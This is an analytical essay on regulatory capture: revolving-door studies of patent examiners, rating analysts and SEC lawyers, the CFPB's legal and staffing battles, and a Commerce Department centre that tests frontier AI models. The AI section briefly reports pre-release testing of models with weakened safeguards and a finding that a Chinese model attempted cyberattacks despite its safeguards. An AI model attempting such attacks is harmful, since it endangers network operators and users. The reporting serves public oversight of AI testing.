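Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later jobs. The patent office assigns applications to examiners in a field more or less at random, so an examiner can't easily pick strong applications from a favorite firm. They also compared how each examiner treated applications from the future employer and from other firms, which rules out the possibility that examiners who leave are just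 more generous to everyone.

Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to law firms that later hired them, a rise of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points compared with an average grant rate of 63 percent. They also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other law firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. Those firms were plausible employers too, and an examiner who hoped to move to the area wouldn't have known which of them would be hiring.

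The timing and geography fit the same explanation. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in strong years. People often like to work near where they studied, and examiners who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. Examiners chose their universities before they saw any applications, so the geographic pattern makes it less likely that good applications attracted examiners to the firms that filed them.

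The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that they were worse. Citations are a rough measure, since an invention can deserve a patent even if nobody builds on it. Still, the lower citations would be hard to explain if these firms got more patents and attracted examiners because their inventions were better.

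In the same data, patents granted by examiners who later left received roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations overall than those their colleagues granted. The examiners who left seem to have been good at their jobs but made exceptions for firms they wanted to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that these exceptions don't require an explicit deal, because examiners may just avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job.

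### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating agencies are private companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and their analysts often move to firms they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared the ratings that departing analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If the departing analyst's rating rises while the other agencies' ratings stay the same, the company's finances probably did not cause the increase.

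The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs but showed no sign of doing so for other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at about a tenth of a standard deviation, which they call modest. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the hiring firms' credit quality.

In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) studied 24,406 ratings that 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the biggest agencies, gave between 2000 and 2009 to securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Twenty-seven percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold securities rated by Moody's. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy without relying on the analyst's own later judgments.

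An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than comparable colleagues was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join one of the banks in any given period, a 78 percent increase on the average of about 7 percent. Kempf also estimated whether the chance of a bank job made analysts work harder, using changes in banks' demand for staff and departures of colleagues who had started in the same year. A one standard deviation increase in that chance improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent.

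But Kempf also found slight leniency. Rating a particular bank's securities generously made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, although being generous in general did not help analysts get hired. Kempf's 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game* estimates that analysts were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating, so for most of them accuracy probably helped their careers more than favoritism did.

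Kempf's study period ends with the financial crisis, when many highly rated mortgage securities failed. An analyst could be more accurate than colleagues while the whole agency was much too optimistic. The study is good evidence about which analysts the banks hired, but it doesn't show that Moody's ratings were sound. Kempf argues that the revolving door was probably not a main cause of the bad ratings and points to other research on the agencies' business model.

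### Bank regulators and other officials

According to Kempf's draft, a 2014 study of bank regulators by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that lenient regulation was associated with worse job prospects in finance. This contradicts the idea that banks reward leniency with jobs. But Tabakovic and Wollmann note that studies of this kind compare different states or periods. If regulators in a strict state move to banks more often, that doesn't show how any one of them treated the bank that hired them.

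Forster and Shive instead studied what happens after a financial firm hires a former regulator. According to Kempf's draft, firms took significantly less risk afterwards, which suggests that they wanted help managing it. If so, the public may gain from the move even though the agency loses an expert. But a firm could also hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful, in which case the new employee did not cause the change.

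Older studies of regulators' careers also conflict. Pablo Spiller found in 1990 that regulators who served during lenient periods were more likely to get industry jobs. In a 2008 study of state insurance commissioners' careers, Martin Grace and Richard Phillips found no evidence that consumers paid more in states that regulated insurance prices than in states with competitive markets. deHaan and colleagues discuss both studies and call the earlier research mixed.

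### Why the results conflict

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the revolving door's effects can vary by agency. That seems right, but much of the disagreement among studies also comes from how they are designed.

An inspector can look strict overall while being lenient to the firms that might hire them. Suppose an inspector visits 100 firms, and a typical colleague would report two violations at each, or 200 in total. To build a reputation, the inspector works harder at 95 of the firms and reports 10 percent more violations there than the colleague would, or 209. At the five firms where they would most like to work, they report only one each, half as many as the colleague would. Their total is 214, so they look 7 percent stricter than the colleague.

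Kempf points out in a draft that this difference appears throughout the research. Studies that measure overall performance, including those of SEC lawyers and bank regulators, tend to find that the revolving door does no harm or even helps. Studies of how people treated the firm that later hired them tend to find favoritism. In one study, stock analysts who were about to join a company they covered became more optimistic about it and more pessimistic about other companies. Leniency and signalling can therefore both occur, and an agency may get better work on most cases in exchange for worse work on a few.

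Officials also differ in how much they can do alone. A junior patent examiner effectively decides each application, because supervisors are busy and mostly approve what examiners submit. SEC cases in deHaan and colleagues' sample averaged more than two agency lawyers and ended up in federal court. The lawyers usually took over the work of a separate investigation team. An SEC lawyer who wanted to do a law firm a favor would have had to get it past all of these people. The patent results are therefore a better guide to routine decisions that one person makes with little review than to large public cases.

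The quality of a regulator's work is also hard to measure. A rating agency's mistakes eventually show up as losses, but nobody knows exactly how strict a regulator should be. Higher damages may mean that an SEC lawyer worked harder, or that the lawyer sought publicity when a smaller penalty would have been fairer. The SEC study therefore shows that many departing lawyers were tough, but not that they served the public well.

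The people who leave also differ from those who stay. SEC lawyers who joined law firms were much more likely to have elite degrees, and they tended to work on cases against smaller companies. Most of the studies also use actual departures to identify which officials wanted industry jobs, so an official who does favors for years but never gets an offer is counted among those who stayed. This makes the two groups look more alike and can hide leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann reduce this problem by including firms where an examiner might have worked, but they still look only at examiners who eventually left.

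On balance, the patent study is the best evidence that officials favor likely employers, because it compares decisions by the same official and finds the pattern in several independent ways. It does not show that banning officials from taking such jobs later would help. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn, as does Kempf, that a ban could deter good candidates and remove a reason to work hard.

### People who arrive from industry

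Almost all of this research is about people who leave an agency or are about to. Researchers know much less about whether people who join an agency from industry favor that industry. The same question arises at the government bodies that test AI models.

deHaan and colleagues made one of the few direct tests. They had career histories for 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come to the SEC from a private law firm. Those lawyers were no softer or tougher than the rest, even if their old firm often defended clients against the SEC. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small enough to miss a modest effect. It also says nothing about how the lawyers treated their own former firms.

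Two studies, from 1979 and 1986, found that members of the Federal Communications Commission with experience in the industry were more supportive of its interests. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó objected that neither study could easily separate the effect of a commissioner's background from the effect of party. A president who wants light regulation may choose people from industry because they already agree with him, and those people would have voted the same way even if they had never worked in broadcasting.

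Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. They see the risk of capture in cultural bias among the heads of SEC divisions, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Division heads can shape which cases a whole office brings, so their views could matter more than those of any single trial lawyer. They are also much harder to study, because there are few of them and they usually change with the administration. Harvey Pitt had argued the accounting industry's case against Levitt's rule and was running the SEC when Enron collapsed, but the data on trial lawyers can't show what difference that made.

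## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: legal independence and its limits

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to protect people who borrow, save and make payments. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Bureau funding that did not depend on an annual vote in Congress, a director whom the president could not fire at will, and a single mission. These features protected the Bureau from most of the pressures that weakened OSHA and the SEC. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will, and in 2025 the Bureau's own leaders tried to dismiss most of its staff.

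### What Congress built in 2010

Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting financial consumers. Several of them were mainly responsible for keeping banks solvent, and a fee that hurts customers can make a bank more solvent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had been able to ban abusive mortgage practices since 1994 but issued no broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which let IndyMac backdate a capital contribution, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised. Congress abolished that office and made consumer protection the new Bureau's only responsibility.

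The funding arrangement dealt with a different weakness, dependence on annual appropriations. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the government rescued in 2008, had been funded that way, and the companies had lobbied to keep its budget small. The Bureau's director instead asks the Federal Reserve for whatever is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap. Dodd-Frank set the cap at 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labor costs. In fiscal 2025 the cap was about $823 million. Members of Congress could not threaten the Bureau's next budget as they had threatened the SEC's under Levitt.

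The director would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A single director can act faster than a commission, which vacancies or a split vote can paralyze, but this structure makes the Bureau's work depend heavily on who holds the job.

### Seila Law and the director's protection

In 2017 the Bureau demanded documents from Seila Law, a California firm that helped people with debts. The firm refused, arguing that the Bureau's structure was unconstitutional. In June 2020 the Supreme Court agreed, ruling by 5 votes to 4 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove the sole head of such a powerful agency. Seven justices voted to leave the rest of the law in place, so the Bureau kept its powers and funding.

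President Biden, a Democrat, was the first to benefit from the end of the director's protection against removal without cause. In January 2021 Kathleen Kraninger, the director Trump had appointed, resigned at Biden's request, and Biden replaced her with Rohit Chopra, a much stricter regulator. Trump fired Chopra in February 2025. If the protection had still been in force, Chopra would have had a strong legal claim to stay until his term ended in late 2026.

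### Money without an annual vote

A trade association of payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at high interest, brought the next challenge. It argued that the Bureau's funding violated Congress's constitutional duty to control spending. An appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in May 2024 by 7 votes to 2. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from a stated source for stated purposes, and that Dodd-Frank met this definition.

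This funding design doesn't help when the director declines to request the money. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, requested no money from the Federal Reserve for one quarter in 2018 and ran the Bureau on its reserves. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director who had just become acting head of the Bureau, also declined the next payment.

Congress can also change the formula. GAO reported that in July 2025 Congress lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. That reduces the fiscal 2025 maximum from about $823 million to about $446 million. The cut was part of a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Unlike the yearly riders against OSHA's ergonomics standard, the lower cap stays until Congress passes another law, because the formula that had protected the Bureau's funding is permanent.

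The Bureau's finance chief told a court in 2026 that the agency could operate indefinitely at its current size under the new cap, as long as spending grew no faster than labor costs, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). By then the Bureau had lost more than a third of its staff. His statement suggests that the cap doesn't require further layoffs, but not that the Bureau could afford to rebuild.

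A dispute over the word "earnings" could have cut off the Bureau's money. Under Dodd-Frank, the Bureau's funds come from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve. Since September 2022 the Federal Reserve had been paying banks more in interest than it received on its bonds. A company that takes in $100 and pays out $110 has earnings of $100 if "earnings" means revenue, and none if it means profit. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, made the profit argument in 2024, and companies that the Bureau was suing used it in their defense. In November 2025 the Justice Department adopted it and concluded that the Bureau had nothing to draw on. The judge in the layoffs case rejected that reading in December, and in January 2026 Vought asked for $145 million. Under the profit reading, the Bureau's funding would depend on interest rates, which have nothing to do with how many consumers need protection.

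Some in Congress want to end the arrangement. In September 2026 a House committee voted 28 to 21 for a bill that would fund the Bureau through annual appropriations, according to National Law Review's *House Financial Services Committee Approves Legislation to Place CFPB Under Congressional Appropriations* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), so the bill has poor prospects in the next Congress.

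### Stop-work orders and mass dismissals

Within days of arriving in February 2025, Vought told employees to stop examining companies and then to stop working altogether. The National Treasury Employees Union, which represents the staff, sued. In March, Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction that blocked mass dismissals while the case continued.

The Bureau tried again in April, after an appeals panel allowed it to dismiss employees it did not need to perform its legal duties. Its plan would have cut the staff by 88 percent, from 1,689 to 207, according to a GAO table in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization funding cuts and litigation* (2026). The division that examines companies would have lost 90 percent of its staff and the enforcement division 80 percent, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Jackson stopped this plan too. An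 appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but the full appeals court set that decision aside in December.

In March 2026 Vought proposed a smaller reduction, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026). In June the appeals court sent the case back to Jackson without letting the layoffs begin. The union and the Bureau then agreed to pause the dispute so that a new director could review the plan. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by January 3, 2027, the two sides must tell the judge whether to continue the pause.

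The lawsuit had force because a statute created the Bureau and listed its duties, so the union could argue that only Congress could abolish the Bureau and that the administration was trying to do so by firing its staff. The government's center for testing AI models has no such statute. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a report by the inspector general that the Bureau shares with the Federal Reserve, found that the attempted staff cuts had limited effects because court orders stopped them. However, the stop-work orders did halt enforcement and supervision for a time.

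But an injunction against dismissals cannot stop employees from resigning. The Bureau's staff fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, a 39 percent drop, according to a later GAO report quoted in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* (2026), from the newsletter Popular Information. In May 2026 the Bureau also announced that it would move all staff to Washington. In *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, Cai (2026) expected the move to lead more of them to resign.

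The inspector general rated the Bureau's information security at level 2 out of 5 and partly blamed these departures, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. One person was left to keep track of all the Bureau's data, including confidential records on the companies it supervises. The Bureau's information chief replied that the agency had reduced vulnerabilities by 55 percent and had no major security incident that fiscal year.

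### What consumers lost

The Bureau used to bring about 29 enforcement actions a year. From April 2025 to October 2026 it brought one, against a financial technology company called Synapse that could not account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. Synapse was bankrupt, so the fine was only $1, but that made its customers eligible for money from the Bureau's fund for victims.

The later GAO report found that the Bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. The Bureau also released some companies from settled cases. In 2024 it ordered Navy Federal Credit Union, which serves military families, to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees. It canceled the order in July 2025, and Popular Information reports that Navy Federal has refunded none of the money. This case was unusual, since most of the companies whose orders the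 Bureau ended in the year to June 2026 had already paid what they owed, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026).

The Bureau defends its new priorities by saying that it now concentrates on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, rather than on cases where customers merely made what earlier officials considered the wrong choice. That is a defensible way to use a small staff, but customers who paid overdraft fees even though their accounts had held enough money are clearly identifiable victims.

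GAO had trouble checking the Bureau's explanations. For its first report, GAO asked the Bureau for comments or a meeting at least five times, and the Bureau refused, according to American Banker's *CFPB blocks GAO investigators in layoff report*. Mark Paoletta, the Bureau's chief legal officer, called GAO's report biased and incomplete but corrected nothing in it. He became acting director in August 2026.

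### Industry lobbying and the administration's own aims

Industry groups clearly influenced some individual rules. In 2024 the Bureau capped most credit card late fees at $8, which it estimated would save cardholders $10 billion a year. The US Chamber of Commerce and banking associations sued. In April 2025 the Bureau joined them in asking the judge to strike down the rule, and he did. Banking associations also pressed Congress to repeal a rule limiting overdraft fees, and Congress did so that spring under the Congressional Review Act. In both cases, industry acted openly and policy shifted in its favor. Harm to the public is likely but not certain, because banks argued that they would make up for lost fees by charging more elsewhere or refusing riskier customers.

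The attempt to close the whole Bureau seems to have been driven more by politics than by industry. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) found that the reorganization was largely a response to executive orders. Trump and Vought have both said they want to close the Bureau, which the administration describes as a politicized burden on free enterprise. Conservatives had wanted to close it for years, but parts of the industry did not, or at least not so abruptly. When the payday lenders' case reached the Supreme Court, mortgage bankers and home builders warned the justices that suddenly invalidating the Bureau's rules could disrupt the housing market.

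Elon Musk had a direct conflict of interest. When he posted "CFPB RIP" in February 2025, he was leading the White House's cost-cutting effort and his company X was preparing a payments service. The Bureau had recently extended its supervision to large payment apps under a rule that Congress later repealed. But Vought gave the stop-work orders, and his hostility to the Bureau is enough to explain them.

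Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, is a former Capital One executive who was the Bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term (Heltman, *CFPB director nomination hearing*, 2026). In February 2025, the Bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of avoiding more than $2 billion in interest payments by misleading savers. Trump did not nominate Johnson until June 2026, so the dismissal is not evidence that Johnson did the bank a favor. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 on party lines that September (Mondaq, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB*, 2026).

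### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

Seila Law concerned agencies with a single head. Commissions with several members relied on an older case, Humphrey's Executor, the leading case for independent regulation. It began when President Franklin Roosevelt, without giving a legal cause, fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deception. Humphrey, whom President Hoover had reappointed, thought the FTC regulated too much and had called it "an instrument of oppression". In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, because their work was more like that of a court or legislature than that of the president.

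In January 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and workers who want to organize. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Two seats were already vacant, so her removal left it unable to issue decisions. Courts briefly reinstated her, but the Supreme Court let the dismissal stand while her case continued, and the board lacked a quorum for most of the year. Regional staff still investigated complaints and held union elections. But an employer ordered to rehire a fired worker could delay doing so by appealing to the board, which couldn't rule on the appeal. The Senate restored the quorum in December 2025 by confirming two new members.

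Companies had been attacking the labor board's protection before this. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, challenged it in court after the board's lawyers accused the company of illegally firing workers. The lawsuit shows that at least one regulated firm wanted the protection gone, but not that the firm persuaded Trump to fire Wilcox.

In March 2025 Trump also fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which were bound by the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* recounts that an appeals court saw "no likelihood of success" for the government. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that result 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026)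 and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, and that all of this is executive power that belongs to the president.

The ruling does not settle whether removal protections survive at the Federal Reserve, which Roberts linked to the early national banks, or at specialized bodies such as the Tax Court. Agencies that exercise no executive power may still have protected members. The same day, the justices ruled 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could stay in office while her case continued, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That decision was narrow and rested on Trump's failure to let Cook answer the accusations against her, according to the National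 Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. *A President Unbound*, a law review article, argues that *Slaughter* also in effect overruled two later decisions that had upheld removal protection for other officials.

### Independence or accountability

Roberts argued that if the president controls an agency, voters know whom to punish when it performs badly. He added that protecting officials from the president does not free them from politics, because it often makes them more dependent on Congress. The SEC's retreat on the auditor rule supports this second point, since the SEC was an independent commission and the pressure came from Congress.

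Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that long terms and seats reserved for both parties depend on removal protection. A president who can fire commissioners at will can dismiss everyone from the other party, as Trump did at the FTC, and then use the agency to reward allies and punish enemies. According to the law firm Weil's *Same as the Old Boss*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also saw a danger because the agencies' powers still exist and now belong to the president. A company that wants an investigation dropped may now need to persuade only the White House.

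Presidential accountability works poorly for the kind of rule the Bureau writes. Few people will base their vote for president on an $8 late fee, so giving the president more control does nothing to correct the asymmetry that Stigler described. But officials who are protected from removal aren't necessarily tougher on industry, as Humphrey showed. If Trump had appointed Vought to a protected five-year term, the next president could not have removed him just to make the Bureau stricter.

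## The US government centre that tests AI models

The federal government tests the most capable AI models at a small center inside the Commerce Department. Congress did not create the center by statute, so it lacks the legal basis that helped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff stop mass dismissals. In 2026 the center lost two directors in about three months, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings. Meanwhile, OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center tests, asked the government to increase the center's funding.

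### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that earlier officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI therefore became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

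The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff test models, often before release, for abilities that matter to national security, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Developers frequently provide versions with weakened or no safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do for someone who got around those safeguards. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It also compares Chinese models with American ones. It leads a taskforce of experts from the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

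The center can test an American company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026. If testers find that a model due out within days can help users break into hospital networks, they can warn the company and other agencies, but they can't order the company to fix or delay the model. If they publicize the problem, the company can refuse to let them test its next model, whereas an oil company can't keep an inspector off its platform for annoying it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has any legal duty to listen to the center.

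The Commerce Department itself has more power, because it can restrict exports. In June 2026 it made Anthropic stop offering its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign users, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later.

The center seems to have tested the technology only days before the order, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the models could do. But Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The center's director did take part in the later talks with Anthropic about restoring access, according to a Politico report relayed in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

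### The budget and the missing statute

Some reports put the center's budget at $10 million and others at $15 million. Congress appropriates $10 million a year, and the center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer says the loan is split over two years, which gives the center about $15 million to spend this year. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the loan pays for 20 specialists, but only for two years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has six to eight times the center's budget, depending on whether the loan is included.

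Both chambers have bills that would establish the center in law. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced a bill that had cleared committee in 2024. It would also require audits of temporary fellows and make technical experts easier to hire, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The House Science Committee advanced a separate bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

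Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million for the center, the most that a House budget rule allowed. Appropriators would still have to provide the money. He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also drafted a much larger AI bill with $100 million for the center. That draft would also have preempted state AI laws, and Transformer reports that the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

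A statute listing the centre's duties, like the one for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, would make it harder to close the centre or hand its work to another agency. The president could still dismiss the director, as the president can dismiss the head of an agency that does executive work. The centre also wouldn't have to publish anything unless Congress wrote that duty into the law.

Some lawmakers also want to move the center. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of taking it out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The departments of Energy, War and State have been suggested as alternatives because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. But splitting the Minerals Management Service did not stop a later administration from loosening drilling rules, and moving the center would leave it under the same president.

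### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the center, but he held the job for only four days. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

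Accounts of what happened differ. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal article, the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and some officials felt the feud with Anthropic was the reason. The Washington Post had reported much the same in April. Mitchell, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, was told that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else. An unnamed Commerce official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

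Both versions say that the administration chose Burns, an expert, and dropped him within days. Both rely on unnamed people, and neither names an official who gives Anthropic as the reason. A sincere concern about conflicts of interest could explain the decision, because Burns would have overseen tests of his last employer's models. But the department presumably knew where he had worked when it chose him, and he could have recused himself from tests of Anthropic's models. Recusal would have had a real drawback, since those models were among the most capable that the center tested.

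His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had spent his career in government and universities. He resigned on July 20. Two named Commerce spokespeople confirmed the basic facts to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), including that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. An unnamed official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. But in April the department had announced him as the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership.

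In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both men (Khanna, 2026). The evidence is much weaker for Fall than for Burns, and Khanna writes elsewhere in the letter that Fall resigned. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none on November 8, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

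### What the center stopped telling the public

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, and the notice disappeared from its website later that month. The department gave no reason. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI testing. The agreements may well have continued, since the centre kept testing models.

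Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May, which would have subjected new models to an extended government review. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, talked him out of it in a last-minute call, according to unnamed people quoted in Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. In early June Trump signed a different order, which put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but not the testing center, in charge of setting up classified tests. The cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

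Unnamed people in the Hindustan Times reprint also said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials then told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The only official quoted by name, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together.

The halt was not complete. In July NIST posted a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained that the center had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study them under the administration's own AI plan. Republicans also noticed the change. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, which cites the Journal's article, praises the center for comparing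 Chinese and American models "in a public fashion".

Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers. That concern applies less clearly to a report on Chinese censorship. The public also learns less about American models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American center found, according to Transformer. The American center may have found just as many and kept them classified. Without published results, Congress has little basis for deciding whether the center deserves more money.

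In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, a firm rewards an agency for withholding information from the legislature. In this case the information also stayed inside the executive branch, but on the reported facts the White House asked for the secrecy and no company rewarded it.

Two other decisions that summer had similar effects. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. It named the Commerce Department, but not the center, as a participant. This is weak evidence that the White House meant to exclude the center, because the department could still send the center's staff. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

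### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. Both officials worked in the administration, so this account doesn't rely on its critics.

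The Associated Press reported in November that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Its sources, two former government officials who were also unnamed, may have been describing the same plan. Some people told the AP that the move could bring the center more attention and money. That is plausible, because the center's tests seem to have counted for little in June, when others had influence with the president. But political staff could also soften or suppress an awkward finding before anyone outside the government heard about it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, said that decisions with such consequences for the public should be explained publicly.

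Since then the government has met the AI companies to discuss next steps under a voluntary self-policing accord signed in September. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A committee to oversee those teams is due to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from December 4. In November, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what the government's testers are for if companies choose their own checkers.

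### People who moved between government and AI companies

The center needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them have worked at a handful of companies. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with what people want. He left in 2021 and ran a nonprofit research group before joining the institute in 2024, whereas Burns would have come straight from a company he would be testing.

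Officials have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Six months before she left, the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on the same day. The Anthropic agreement may have given the institute an opportunity to be lenient toward her future employer, but it published too few results for researchers to compare how strictly it treated the two companies' models. Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic, and Ronnie Chatterji, once the Commerce Department's chief economist, later became chief economist at OpenAI. Neither man ran the testing program, but both brought their new employers knowledge of how Washington makes technology policy.

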